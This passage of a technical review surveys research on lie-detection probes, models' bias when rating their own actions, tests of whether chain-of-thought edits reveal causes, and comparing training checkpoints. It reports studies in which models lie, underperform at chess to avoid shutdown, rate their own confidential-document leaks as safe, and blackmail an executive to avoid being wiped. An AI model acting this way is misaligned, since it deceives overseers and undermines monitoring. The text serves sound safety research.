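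| Own | Borrowed | In between | Close to the most |
| Own | Own | In between | Few |

The all-borrowed combination, in which the probe's training text matches the text it has to classify, also had the highest AUROC. Hollinsworth and colleagues add that the DolusChat replies are short and contain fewer failures to follow instructions, which probably gives a linear probe a cleaner signal. But a developer who trains a probe on stored lies and then applies it to the model's own replies is using the combination that produced the most false alarms, even if the probe did well on stored text.

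The strictest settings are those at which the probe has to catch nearly every lie, and there a modest loss of separation causes a great many false alarms. Suppose that the scores of truthful and deceptive replies follow two bell curves of equal width. The share of truthful replies flagged would then be:

| Lies the probe must catch | With an AUROC of 0.98 | With an AUROC of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | 17% |
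| 90% | 5% | 30% |
| 99% | 28% | 70% |

These false alarms made little difference to the honesty of the final models. In the models with 70 billion parameters, the four combinations led to deception rates that mostly agreed within noise. This is because a truthful reply scores 1 whether or not the probe flags it, so a false alarm wastes the expensive labeller's time without changing the ranking. The rankings depend on the share of lies caught, and the researchers compared the combinations at the same shares. Similar deception rates therefore don't show that the probes worked equally well.

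At 8 billion parameters, however, models fine-tuned on borrowed text deceived less often than models fine-tuned on their own text, whichever text the probe was trained on.

The researchers scaled the activations differently for the borrowed-text probe and the own-text probe and used different regularization settings, which could explain part of the difference between the two probes. The rise in false alarms when the borrowed-text probe is tested on the model's own replies instead of borrowed ones is more reliable evidence, because the probe's training method is the same in both cases.

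Even there, the models' own replies differed in length as well as authorship, being longer than the borrowed ones. A change of subject can hurt a probe's performance in a similar way, even when all the text is borrowed. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on MASK, a set of examples in which a model is under pressure to deceive, and applied them to DolusChat. On Qwen models, probes that caught 90% of lies also flagged more than 30% of truthful replies, though probes on Llama models did better.

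Hollinsworth and colleagues also checked whether their results depend on which model's activations the probe reads. For their main results, they fed the trained model's replies through the original model and applied the probe there, so the replies were borrowed text for the model that processed them. They then repeated the measurement with a probe trained and tested on the trained model's own activations, and the rates of undetected deception agreed within error. But training had kept the two models close, so the check is weak evidence about models that are further apart.

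### Lies without an instruction to lie

In a minority of cases, the models deceived without being told to. The held-out test data contained 271 such replies from the 8-billion-parameter model and 122 from the larger one. The probes hardly detected these replies, which are the study's closest examples of natural lies.

Hollinsworth and colleagues measured how often probes scored a deceptive reply higher than the truthful reply to the same prompt, where guessing gives 0.5. For instructed lies, the rate was between 0.90 and 1.00. For spontaneous lies, it was 0.54 on the smaller model and 0.53 on the larger with probes trained on borrowed text, and 0.61 and 0.72 with probes trained on the model's own text. At the threshold in use, the detector flagged only 9% of the smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the larger model's.

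The labels may explain some of this failure. The spontaneous lies mostly mislead by omission or euphemism, and a few barely mislead at all. In one, a religious leader asks how safe donation shipments have been, and the reply labeled deceptive discloses, in nearly the same words as the truthful one, that explosives got through. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as strong evidence that the detector is broken.

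The instructed lies may also have been unusually easy to detect. Some contain stage directions such as "nervous smile", which a probe could pick up without representing honesty. If so, a developer who tests a probe only on instructed lies would overestimate how well it detects natural ones, even if the model wrote all the test text.

### Detectors trained on a model's own lies

If a detector learns the wrong features from borrowed lies, the obvious remedy is to train it on the model's own lies. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues tried this in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (August 2026), a project for Anthropic's fellowship programme. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings designed to make models lie.

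The researchers first asked a question neutrally to find out what the model believed, then asked it again under pressure and checked whether the answer contradicted the first. In one setting, the system prompt tells a chess program that it will be shut down for good if its rating rises above 1,200. The model picks a weak move and sticks to it when asked to reconsider. In another, earlier examples teach the model that a star marks the right answer. It then chooses a starred wrong answer and justifies the choice without mentioning the star.

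GPT-5 reviewed the candidate lies with full information about each case and changed about 25% of the labels. Its reliability is uncertain, since it was compared with a human annotator on at most ten examples per category, and agreement ranged from 60% to 100%.

For the main experiment, Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned models from the Gemma-3 family to answer questions such as "Did you lie?" at the end of a transcript. They trained each detector on half of the lie types and tested it on both halves:

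| Lie types in the test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Included in training, before fine-tuning | 0.60 |
| Included in training, after fine-tuning | 0.95 |
| Left out of training, after fine-tuning | 0.70 to 0.75 |

On new lie types, the fine-tuned detectors did only slightly better than the same models prompted without training. Neither further training nor a wider mix of lies closed the gap. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, scored 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompting alone.

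How well a detector carried over to a new setting depended on how similar the lies looked. A detector trained on a model's denials that it could handle ASCII art also caught deliberate underperformance at chess, since both involve claiming an inability. Training on factual lies did not help detect lies told while playing a role. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that the detectors learned the surface form of each setting, such as the pattern of agreeing with the user.

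In some settings the model may not have been lying. The model that follows the star may choose its answer by one process and write its explanation by another that has no information about the star. The explanation would be false, but nothing in the model would mark it as a lie. Similarly, a model playing a company spokesman may represent different beliefs while in the role. A detector trained with such outputs labelled as lies can score highly by recognising the setting, which will not help it elsewhere.

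The study has no matching set of detectors trained only on borrowed lies, so it can't show whether training on the model's own text helped. It does show that a detector trained and tested on a model's own text can still fail when the model lies in a new way, so developers have to cover different kinds of lies as well as use text from the right source.

Probes meant to warn of an action before it happens can have a similar weakness. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (Fomin, David and LeVi) reports negative results for three methods on three model families. One method trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the last token of unsafe prefills. As the title indicates, such a probe may respond to the situation the prefill creates rather than to what the model is about to do. An evaluator who tested the probe only on unsafe prefills and harmless text could easily mistake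 detecting the situation for predicting the action.

### Monitors that rate their own work

Before any fine-tuning, the models in Hopkins and colleagues' study detected lies better when asked whether the AI in a transcript had lied than when asked whether they themselves had lied. This matters because models are commonly used to check their own work. A coding assistant may review a program change it wrote, or an agent may rate the risk of an action it proposed.

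In *Self-Attribution Bias* (March 2026), Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues tested ten models in this double role. They kept the action the same and changed where it appeared. In the neutral format, the model received the action in a user's message at the start of a new conversation. In the previous-turn format, the action appeared in an earlier assistant turn, and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn format, the model produced the action and the rating in a single reply.

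Models tended to rate the same action as safer or more correct when it was in their own turn. The effect appeared in every model, though not in every setting. In one test, comments hidden in program files had led the model to write insecure code, and the monitor was five times as likely to approve that code when it was in the model's own turn. In another, Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave a leak of confidential documents a risk rating of 9 or 10 out of 10 in the neutral format, but 0 when the leak was in its own turn. Reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

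Khullar and colleagues measured the loss in accuracy by having models fix bugs in real software and rate their fixes, then running the software's tests to see which fixes worked.

| Where the model's own fix appeared | AUROC for telling working fixes from failed ones |
|---|---|
| User's message in a new conversation | 0.99 |
| Earlier assistant turn | 0.92 |
| Same turn as the rating | 0.89 |

The monitor ranked up to 11% of pairs the wrong way round, compared with 1% in the neutral format. Its ratings rose more for failed fixes than for working ones, which brought the two groups closer together. The near-perfect score in the neutral format suggests most of the failed fixes were easy to spot, so the drop may be larger or smaller for subtler mistakes.

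The paper also reports AUROCs of 0.99 for both assistant-turn formats when the code is borrowed. However, Claude Sonnet 4 rated the borrowed code, which GPT-5 wrote, while GPT-5 rated its own, so the difference could come from the raters. The figures in the table don't have this problem, because the model always rates its own code and only the placement changes.

Khullar and colleagues provide better evidence that authorship matters. They had many models rate their own and one another's work, and compared each rater's scores for each writer in the previous-turn format with those in the neutral format. The largest increases were mostly in cases where a model rated its own work. This differs from the self-preference that Roytburg and colleagues examined in judges, because here the model rates the same text in both formats.

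Telling the models who wrote the code affected their ratings much less than placing the code in the assistant's turn. When a neutral prompt named either the model itself or another model as the author, average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale. Letting the models reason more did not consistently reduce the bias.

The bias can also appear with actions the model did not choose. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier version of this research, reports that models forced to click a phishing link rated the click as 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation. Stored examples can therefore reveal some of the bias in some settings. But in the coding tests, much of the bias disappeared with borrowed code, so a developer who tested a self-review prompt on stored code could wrongly conclude that the prompt works as well as the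 neutral format.

Khullar and colleagues used fairly simple tasks and did not study long sessions in which an agent takes many steps. A simple remedy is to copy the action and its background into a new conversation and ask for the rating there. This takes more computation than a follow-up question, which can reuse computation from the original conversation.

### Setting an alarm threshold on stored examples

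A detector gives each reply a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which a score raises an alarm. Suppose 1% of stored honest replies exceed the threshold, and the model writes 100,000 honest replies a day. The developer will expect about 1,000 false alarms a day. If the model's own style raises the scores so that half of its honest replies exceed the threshold, there will be 50,000. If its style lowers all the scores, there will be few alarms, true or false, and the developer may wrongly conclude that the model rarely lies.

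AUROC gives no warning of either problem, because it stays the same if every score rises or falls by the same amount.

Cooney and colleagues trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and kept only examples in which the model's written reasoning revealed the hidden belief. They set each probe's threshold so that it flagged 1% of replies from Alpaca, a stored set of ordinary instructions and answers. One probe, of a design published in 2025, had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on models instructed to lie but 0.52 on the models trained to lie. Its AUROC fell much less, from 0.91 to 0.75.

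If the probe still flagged only 1% of honest answers, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean it caught about 5% of the lies. If the scores were bell-shaped, an AUROC of 0.75 would allow a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 at the best threshold. On that rough estimate, half of the fall in balanced accuracy came from poorer separation and half from a badly placed threshold.

This probe also did poorly when a system prompt told a model that hadn't been trained to lie to hide the user's gender, so it seems to have failed mainly because of the kind of lie rather than the training. Another probe, which read the model's activations as it answered the question "did you lie?", scored 0.85 on those instructed models but had a median of 0.65 on the trained ones, so the training probably caused its lower score.

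A monitor that read the models' written reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But the researchers had selected examples in which that reasoning revealed the lie, which favoured this monitor.

Thresholds can also be set incorrectly even when the text stays the same. Cooney and colleagues repeated an earlier lie-detection study and found a discrepancy in its code for setting the threshold. The original paper reported that the probe caught at least 96% of lies at a false-alarm rate of 1%. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2%.

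As with an entropy alarm, a developer can easily fix part of this by setting the threshold on the model's own ordinary replies, which are plentiful and mostly honest. This doesn't require examples of the model lying. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, about 10 in 1,000 honest replies should exceed the threshold, and a person can read the flagged ones to check that they aren't lies.

However, it controls only false alarms. If the probe separates lies poorly in the model's own text, a threshold that keeps false alarms at 1% will let most lies through. No threshold will help if the relevant direction in the activations differs in the model's own text, as Asvin G. and Lindsey found for entropy and surprise. The developer can't measure the share of natural lies caught without a set of natural lies, and the share of instructed lies caught is likely to overestimate it.

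For a monitor that rates actions, the right threshold also depends on the format. If the model rates bad code higher when the code is in its own turn, a threshold chosen on stored code in a user's message will let more bad code through. A developer who keeps the cheaper follow-up question should therefore choose the threshold from ratings of work the model has just done itself.

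## Do edits to a model's reasoning show what caused its decision?

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the monitor that did best in the lie-detection tests above read this reasoning. A developer who relies on such a monitor needs to know how much the written reasoning affects the decision, because a model could give one reason and act on another. Researchers usually test this by changing the reasoning and checking whether the decision changes. The tested model seldom writes the new words, so the result may depend on how it responds to text it didn't write.

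### Changing a sentence and checking the answer

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran an early version of this test on a 175-billion-parameter chat model. They had it reason through multiple-choice questions, then either cut the reasoning short or had a second model put a mistake into one sentence. In one example, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The second model changed the 24% to 20%. Continuing from there, the tested model calculated that 6% of the population own at least four, instead of 7.2%, and picked a wrong option.

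When Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short, the effect varied widely by topic. Reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. They took an unchanged answer as a sign that the model had chosen it before reasoning. They presented each of their tests as a way to rule out one kind of misleading reasoning, not as proof that the reasoning showed how the model reached its answer.

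*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) applied the idea on a much larger scale. The researchers had OpenAI's o3 write a flawed argument for each of 7,186 problems, then placed these arguments at the start of twelve open models' reasoning. They judged 49.7% of the outputs unfaithful, mostly because the reasoning and the answer didn't agree. But they also counted an output as unfaithful if the inserted argument changed neither the model's later reasoning nor its answer. A model that points out the flaw and returns to its original answer is therefore counted as unfaithful, even though its reasoning worked as it should.

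Models often recover from edits to their reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) made seven kinds of edit to the reasoning of nine open models, on problems that all nine could solve. The models usually still reached the right answer, even when the edit inserted a false fact or a paragraph from Wikipedia. Expressions of doubt such as "Wait" became more frequent just after an edit and returned to normal within about five sentences. One model wrote "Wait" after a correct step that another model had supplied, then confirmed that the step was right.

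If an edit leaves the answer unchanged, the model may have ignored its reasoning or used it to repair the damage from the edit. A changed answer is also ambiguous. Of the seven edits, a paraphrase that changed only the style lowered accuracy most consistently. It removed most expressions of doubt, and the models then continued in the same confident style. Even when a false sentence changes the answer, this shows only that text in that position can influence the model, not that the original sentence caused the original answer.

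### Letting the model write the replacement

Researchers can avoid borrowed words by resampling, which means cutting the reasoning at some point and letting the model write the rest again, many times. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used this to measure how much a sentence S matters. They generated 100 continuations that kept S and 100 from just before it, where the model could write something else. The importance of S is the divergence between the two sets of final answers:

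importance(S) = KL( answers after a different sentence, answers after S )

The model often writes nearly the same sentence again, which reveals little about what S does. Bogdan and colleagues therefore counted only continuations in which the new sentence differed enough in meaning from S. They measured this difference with a program that turns sentences into lists of numbers and compares them.

On hard maths problems, this method gave the most weight to sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer, gave the most weight to calculations. The older method doesn't count a plan's effect on calculations that the model has yet to write, even if the plan makes them almost certain.

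### One message from four sources

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) directly compared resampled sentences with borrowed ones. In their main scenario, the model is an email assistant called Alex, which learns from the company's emails that an executive named Kyle will wipe it at 5pm and is having an affair. The researchers collected 20 reasoning traces that ended in blackmail from each of four open reasoning models, and generated 100 continuations for every sentence. They also used a scenario about whistleblowing.

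They then tried to steer the models away from these actions by inserting one sentence that expressed, for example, doubt or an ethical concern. The sentence came from the researchers, another model, the same model in a different run, or the same model at the point of insertion. In the last case, they sampled many possible next sentences and kept those with the intended meaning.

The table gives the immediate effect of each kind of insertion, which the researchers judged from the 128 characters before it and the 128 after (percent of insertions):

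| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: acknowledged only | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 24.5 | 10.7 | 64.7 | 14.0 | 78.5 |
| Another model | 26.1 | 9.7 | 64.2 | 25.7 | 70.5 |
| Same model, different run | 27.6 | 10.3 | 62.0 | 17.8 | 77.8 |
| Same model, resampled in place | 11.4 | 21.1 | 67.4 | 7.1 | 87.4 |

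In the blackmail scenario, the models ignored resampled sentences less than half as often as the other sentences. But this was mostly because they acknowledged the resampled sentences more often, and they changed their plans only 3 to 5 percentage points more often.

The effects on the final decisions differed far more. Borrowed sentences usually had little effect on the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing, while resampled ones lowered them substantially, by 100% in the most extreme cases.

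The local measure may not show this gap because it counts a change of plan in any direction. After the handwritten sentence "But wait, is this really the right approach?", one model dropped the idea of using Kyle's passcode and turned to exploiting the affair. After the resampled sentence "However, that's speculative", a model considered emailing the board about the strategic risks of the wipe. Only the second change leads away from blackmail, but the measure counts both. A model can also change its plan for a sentence or two and then return to the original, which a 128-character window would not show.

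The third row of the table suggests that using the tested model's own writing may not solve the problem. In the blackmail scenario, sentences the model wrote in another run had no effect slightly more often than sentences it did not write. This report counts both as borrowed text, because the model's own sentences were also written in another context. Fit to the context seems to matter at least as much as authorship.

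In slides from March 2026, Macar and colleagues suggest that borrowed sentences trigger error correction because the model treats them as "not me" or "not relevant". The "not relevant" explanation fits this row better. The tests of prefill awareness found that models rarely mention edited text unless someone asks.

### Does resampling pick the easy cases?

A resampled sentence is one the model was likely to write. If the model was likely to write "I'm not sure this is right", it may already have been close to changing its decision, which may partly explain why resampled sentences have a larger effect.

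As with prefills, the same sentence after the same history leads to the same range of continuations, whoever wrote it. The sources can differ only in which sentences they supply and in how often they supply them at each point. Those differences can still be large, as in this invented case with two points in a trace:

| Point in the trace | Chance that the model expresses doubt | Blackmail without doubt | Blackmail with doubt |
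|---|---|---|---|
| Model is wavering | 20% | 60% | 10% |
| Model is committed | 0.1% | 90% | 88% |

A researcher who inserts one handwritten doubt at each of the two points finds an average fall of 26 percentage points. Another researcher samples from the model equally often at both points, collects every doubt it produces, and finds an average fall of about 50 points. At each point, doubt has the same effect in both experiments. The averages differ because nearly all of the doubts the model produces come from the first point.

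Macar and colleagues inserted sentences at the five points in each trace where resampling had already changed the outcome most, which could have favoured resampling. They found a similar pattern when they repeated the experiment at random points, so the choice of points is not the main explanation. They also had an AI agent write sentences using the model's own token probabilities. These were still less effective than resampled sentences, so improbable wording is unlikely to be the only reason borrowed sentences fail. But neither control gives equal weight to points where the model readily expresses doubt and points where it hardly ever does. A resampled sentence can also be more specific than a stock phrase. For example, the resampled sentence "However, that's speculative" responds to the plan in the previous sentence, while the stock phrase "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could go anywhere.

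The advantage also depends on the task. On maths problems, resampled sentences had no local effect 32.3% of the time, more often than any other kind, compared with 9.2% for handwritten ones. Yet resampled sentences also had the highest average on a separate five-point scale of local effect (3.84, against 3.49 to 3.59), so even the two local measures give conflicting results here.

For a fairer comparison, a researcher could sample many sentences at each point, split them into those that express doubt and those that don't, and compare the outcomes of the two groups. Because the model's sentences are sampled at random, this works like a randomised trial at each point. The researcher could then average the results, giving each point equal weight. Where the model never expresses doubt, the researcher would have to insert a sentence from elsewhere to measure the effect of doubt.

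The two methods also suit different purposes. A developer who wants to prevent blackmail by inserting a fixed warning into the reasoning needs the result for handwritten sentences, which is discouraging. A researcher who wants to know how doubt affects a model's ordinary decisions needs the resampled result, because it gives more weight to the points where doubt actually occurs, which is appropriate for that question.

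### Ideas that come back

Deleting a sentence from a model's reasoning doesn't necessarily remove the idea, because the model can write it again later. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) compared four ways of altering a single step, including deletion and replacement with filler, and found that their effects were highly correlated. But all four left the rest of the reasoning in place, so later steps could restate what the edit removed.

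Macar and colleagues measured this tendency, which they call resilience. They remove a sentence, let the model continue, and search the new text for the sentence closest in meaning to the one removed. If it is close enough, they resample from that point and search again. The resilience score is the number of rounds that the idea survives.

Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest scores in all four models and disappeared after about one to four rounds. Their importance was between about 0.001 and 0.003 when recalculated using only continuations in which the idea never came back. If these figures are in nats and blackmail happens about half the time, that is a shift of 2 to 4 percentage points in the blackmail rate, less than the standard error of a rate estimated from 100 continuations. Inserting extra statements about survival, whether borrowed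 or resampled, also had almost no effect.

Sentences that planned the blackmail had much higher importance, partly because of how importance is measured. A continuation that never contains anything like "threaten to expose his affair" very likely has no blackmail, whatever made the model drop the idea. The same selection would probably exaggerate the importance of self-preservation too, if models that stop mentioning survival are also less likely to blackmail. That makes the near-zero result for self-preservation more convincing.

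The conference abstract of *Thought Branches* concludes that these statements are "not a meaningful driver of blackmail". That finding is about the sentences and doesn't show that the threat of being wiped has no influence. However many sentences the researchers remove, every continuation starts from a prompt that contains the emails about the wipe and tells the model to consider what its situation means for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. To test the threat itself, they would have to change the emails. Macar and colleagues also caution that their method can't detect motives that the model represents internally but doesn't write down.

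### Reasoning written under a hint

Sometimes the suspected cause is in the prompt and the reasoning never mentions it. Macar and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They chose 40 questions on which the hint made that answer at least 10 percentage points more common. For each question, they took a trace in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt and had the model continue from the first sentence of the trace, then from the first two, and so on, sampling 100 continuations each time.

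Once the hint is removed, any remaining influence must come from the transplanted sentences. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, with no single sentence causing most of the rise. The word "Wait" was also 30% less common in reasoning written under a hint. Macar and colleagues call such reasoning "nudged" because the hint biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider, and these biases add up.

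*Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, a replication on a personal website, fed the same traces to two smaller models. (CoT, or chain of thought, means written reasoning.) A 1.5-billion-parameter relative of the original model gave the hinted answer 29% of the time with no transplanted reasoning and 92.5% with the whole trace. For Qwen3-1.7B, which has a different training history, the rate rose from 31% to 77%. The whole trace usually comes close to stating its answer, so the final figures are less informative than the gradual rise before them. The replication also found that 47 entries in the source data contained only 38 different questions.

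Its most useful addition is a control that uses reasoning the original model wrote without a hint and that led to the correct answer. Given this reasoning, the first small model's share of correct answers rose from 33% to 91%, and the second's rose from 36% to 84%. So these models tend to follow whatever reasoning they are given. A successful transplant shows that the text alone can lead a model to the hinted answer, but not that the text carries a special trace of the hint. To measure how much of the hint's influence bypasses the text, a researcher could have a model continue the same partial reasoning with and without the hint, then compare the answers.

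Transplanted reasoning has a strong effect, unlike single sentences from other runs, although both are borrowed text. This is likely because the transplanted reasoning forms a connected argument about the question the model is answering.

### When an edit may overstate the effect

Edits that insert text the model didn't write seem to understate the influence of reasoning on decisions like blackmail, but they can also overstate it. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) had small models follow a chain of two to six facts about invented names and write down each step. For every step, they knew which final answer would follow if the model had written a different name.

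In one test, researchers replaced a name in the model's written reasoning with another name. In a second test, they left the text unchanged and replaced the model's activations at that name with activations from a run in which the model had written the other name. Qwen3-4B switched to the predicted answer in 88.2% of cases after the text edit and 76.9% after the activation edit. In matched cases, 111 answers switched only after the text edit and 14 only after the activation edit. The researchers conclude that text edits overstate how much the answer depends on the written steps.

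Some of the gap may instead come from the activation method. The correct answer depends on a fact in the prompt, yet overwriting the activations for that fact switched only 83% of answers. The method therefore seems to miss some real effects, which could account for nearly half of the gap. The high rate for text edits is also unsurprising, because a new name in a fixed format fits its context far better than a doubt inserted in the middle of a plan.

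Resampling is limited in a different way because it measures a sentence's total effect, including everything the sentence leads the model to write next. To isolate direct links, Bogdan and colleagues kept the later text fixed, blocked the model's attention to one sentence, and measured how its predictions for each later sentence changed. The results correlated only weakly with those from resampling, at 0.20 on average and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) also notes that resampling is less local than such methods and takes a lot of compute. The traces in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens, so generating 100 continuations for every sentence takes 14,400 continuations, or roughly 30 million tokens if the average continuation is half as long as the trace.

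In a study of how Qwen3-8B decides whether to interview a job applicant, Macar and colleagues generated 500 traces for each version of a CV, resampled only once from each sentence, and averaged the effects over groups of similar sentences. This estimates the influence of a type of sentence, not of one sentence in one trace. "But the question is whether to interview" made a yes more likely for all eight CVs, apparently because it made clear that this wasn't the final hiring decision. "Therefore, the answer is no" came before a rejection 99% of the time but had almost no effect, because the earlier reasoning had already determined the answer.

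## Which history to use when comparing two checkpoints

Suppose a developer gives a coding assistant another round of training and wants to know whether it now misbehaves more often. Call the checkpoint before this round A and the one after it B. If the developer gives both the same tasks, and A misbehaves in 2% of cases and B in 10%, then B misbehaves more often, but the test doesn't show what the training changed. B may respond worse than A would in the same situation. Or it may respond much as A does but get into risky situations more often, for example by leaving itself with a broken program and no time to fix it.

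Training changes both what a model does after a given history and which histories the model produces. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (Nie, 2026) separates these two effects. Nie tested the idea on Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a very small open model. Overly aggressive training on worked solutions made one copy worse at its target task, school maths. Nie then used this copy as a teacher. The student model wrote the start of each solution, the teacher continued it for a short stretch, and the student learned from the continuation. The student scored 46.6% on the maths test, compared with the teacher's 42.0%, and also beat the teacher on tests of truthfulness and general knowledge.

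According to Nie, the teacher still gave useful guidance when it started from the student's histories, even though it did badly from its own. But the student may have changed less from the original model than the teacher did. The original model scored 44.8% in maths and beat both the student and the teacher on the other two tests. Having the damaged teacher finish the student's half-written solutions, and scoring the results, would help to decide between these explanations.

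### Every checkpoint on every history

A crossed design makes that kind of swap in every direction. The tester collects transcripts from A, from B and from a neutral third source, and cuts each one at a point where the assistant is about to act. Both checkpoints then write the next step. Let r(M, S) be the rate at which checkpoint M misbehaves on histories from source S. All the numbers here are invented:

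| Source of the histories | A misbehaves | B misbehaves | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 3% | 1 point |
| B | 6% | 10% | 4 points |
| Neutral | 3% | 4.75% | 1.75 points |

The simple test compares only r(A, A) and r(B, B), which differ by 8 points. There are two ways to split that gap:

r(B, B) − r(A, A) = [r(B, A) − r(A, A)] + [r(B, B) − r(B, A)] = 1 + 7

r(B, B) − r(A, A) = [r(B, B) − r(A, B)] + [r(A, B) − r(A, A)] = 4 + 4

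In both lines, the first bracket gives the effect of changing the checkpoint and the second gives the effect of changing the histories. A developer who uses the first line will attribute seven-eighths of the increase to the histories, and one who uses the second will attribute half. Both splits are valid, so a report should give the whole table instead of just one of them.

To see why the order matters, suppose 5% of A's histories and 25% of B's are risky, and the rest are ordinary. A misbehaves 1% of the time after an ordinary history and 21% after a risky one, while B's rates are 1.25% and 36.25%. These figures reproduce the first two rows of the table. B handles risky histories much worse than A does, but the difference hardly shows on A's transcripts because risky histories are rare there.

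Three of the 8 points appear only when B is given its own histories (10 − 3 − 6 + 2 = 3). Averaging the two splits would give 2.5 and 5.5 and hide those 3 points. This matters when choosing a remedy, because a developer could remove them either by keeping B out of risky situations or by training it to act better in them.

Each of the other two rows uses text written by one of the checkpoints. A source favours the model nearest to it, and large chat models are more certain on their own writing, so part of the gap in those rows could come from authorship. The neutral row controls for this by using text that neither checkpoint wrote. Its gap of 1.75 points still depends on the mix of histories in the source, 10% of which are risky, and a different mix would give a different gap.

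The two extra cells take little additional compute when transcripts are long. The simple test already needs a full set of transcripts from each checkpoint, and crossing them adds only one step per transcript. Precise results take more compute because they need many histories. With 1,000 independent histories per cell, the 1-point difference in the top row has a standard error of 0.7 points, before any gain from pairing, and the 3 extra points have a standard error of 1.4 points.

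### Measuring divergence in both directions

Published comparisons seldom cover every combination of checkpoint and history. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to make Gemma-3-12B-IT state fewer falsehoods, with rewards from probes on the original model's activations. To test whether training had changed the model mainly where it had been making things up, they had both the original and the trained model write long factual answers. They then measured the KL divergence between the two models' next-token predictions, separately for claims that a fact-checking model could support and those it could not.

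| Who wrote the answers | Direction of the KL divergence | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Original to trained | 0.0127 | 0.0166 |
| Trained model | Trained to original | 0.0151 | 0.0187 |

The figures are in nats per token. In both rows, the models differ more on unsupported claims, by 31% and 24%. The paper's main text gives 10% to 20%, which doesn't match its table. The agreement between the rows is useful because a difference that appeared only on one model's text might have come from that model's word choice. However, the answers varied widely, with standard deviations of about half the averages or more.

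The rows can't show whether the models differ more on the trained model's text than on the original's, because Prasad and colleagues changed both which model wrote the text and the direction of the divergence. Either change could explain the rise from 0.0127 to 0.0151. Adding the two missing combinations would take almost no extra computation, because computing the divergence in one direction already requires both models' full predictions at every token.

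The same project illustrates how much the history can matter. In the complete system, probes flagged doubtful claims, the model wrote a correction or retraction, and the system inserted this into the answer before the model continued. Falsehoods fell by 58%. Of those 58 points, 10 came from the trained model's ordinary writing, 13 from fixing the flagged claims, and 35 from having the corrections in the history, which made the model's later text more accurate.

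Researchers can also have two models write parts of the same text. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) has a base model write most of an answer while a version trained with reinforcement learning chooses the token at selected points, then swaps the roles. If a few tokens from the trained model are enough for the base model to reach the trained model's accuracy, much of the benefit of training comes from producing better histories to continue from.

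### Why reweighting fails for long texts

A developer with thousands of stored transcripts from A may hope to estimate what happens on B's histories without having B write any. In principle, reweighting makes this possible. If B is three times as likely as A to write a certain history, the developer counts it three times. The weight of a history h with n tokens is

w(h) = B(h) / A(h) = [B(h₁) / A(h₁)] × … × [B(hₙ | h₁ … hₙ₋₁) / A(hₙ | h₁ … hₙ₋₁)]

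The average of w(h) × f(h) over A's histories equals the plain average of f(h) over B's, as long as A could write every history that B could.

The weight has to cover the entire history. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026), which deals with the same problem in reinforcement learning, notes that practical methods often correct only for the choice of the current token. They don't correct for the preceding text, which the other model wrote, and the mismatch in that text accumulates from token to token.

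The cost of a full correction is that a few transcripts end up with nearly all the weight. The effective sample size is roughly the number of transcripts divided by the average squared weight. Take the two-token models from the case for fixed text, where A gives the tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and B gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The weights are 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.67 for the first token and 0.4 / 0.1 = 4 for the second. On A's text, the average squared weight is

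0.9 × 0.67² + 0.1 × 4² = 0.4 + 1.6 = 2

If each model's predictions stay the same at every step, this average doubles with each token. After ten tokens it is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so a thousand of A's transcripts are about as useful as one of B's. The second token appears at least four times in 62% of B's ten-token texts but in only 1.3% of A's, so that 1.3% has to represent most of what B would write.

Reweighting in the other direction is easier because B spreads its predictions more widely. The average squared weight grows by a factor of 1.375 per token, reaching about 24 after ten tokens, but it still exceeds 60 trillion after a hundred.

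Real checkpoints are usually much closer than this. When two predictions are nearly the same, the average squared weight is about 1 plus twice the KL divergence. With Prasad and colleagues' figures, it would be about 1.03 per token. If that held throughout a text, the effective sample size would shrink by a factor of about 19 over 100 tokens and by a factor of several trillion over 1,000. Reweighting may therefore work for short answers from closely related checkpoints, but not for an agent's transcript.

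Reweighting can also fail on a short text if the sampling program discarded unlikely tokens. A then had no chance of writing some histories that B might write, so those histories are missing from A's sample and can't be reweighted.

### Continuing from several cut points

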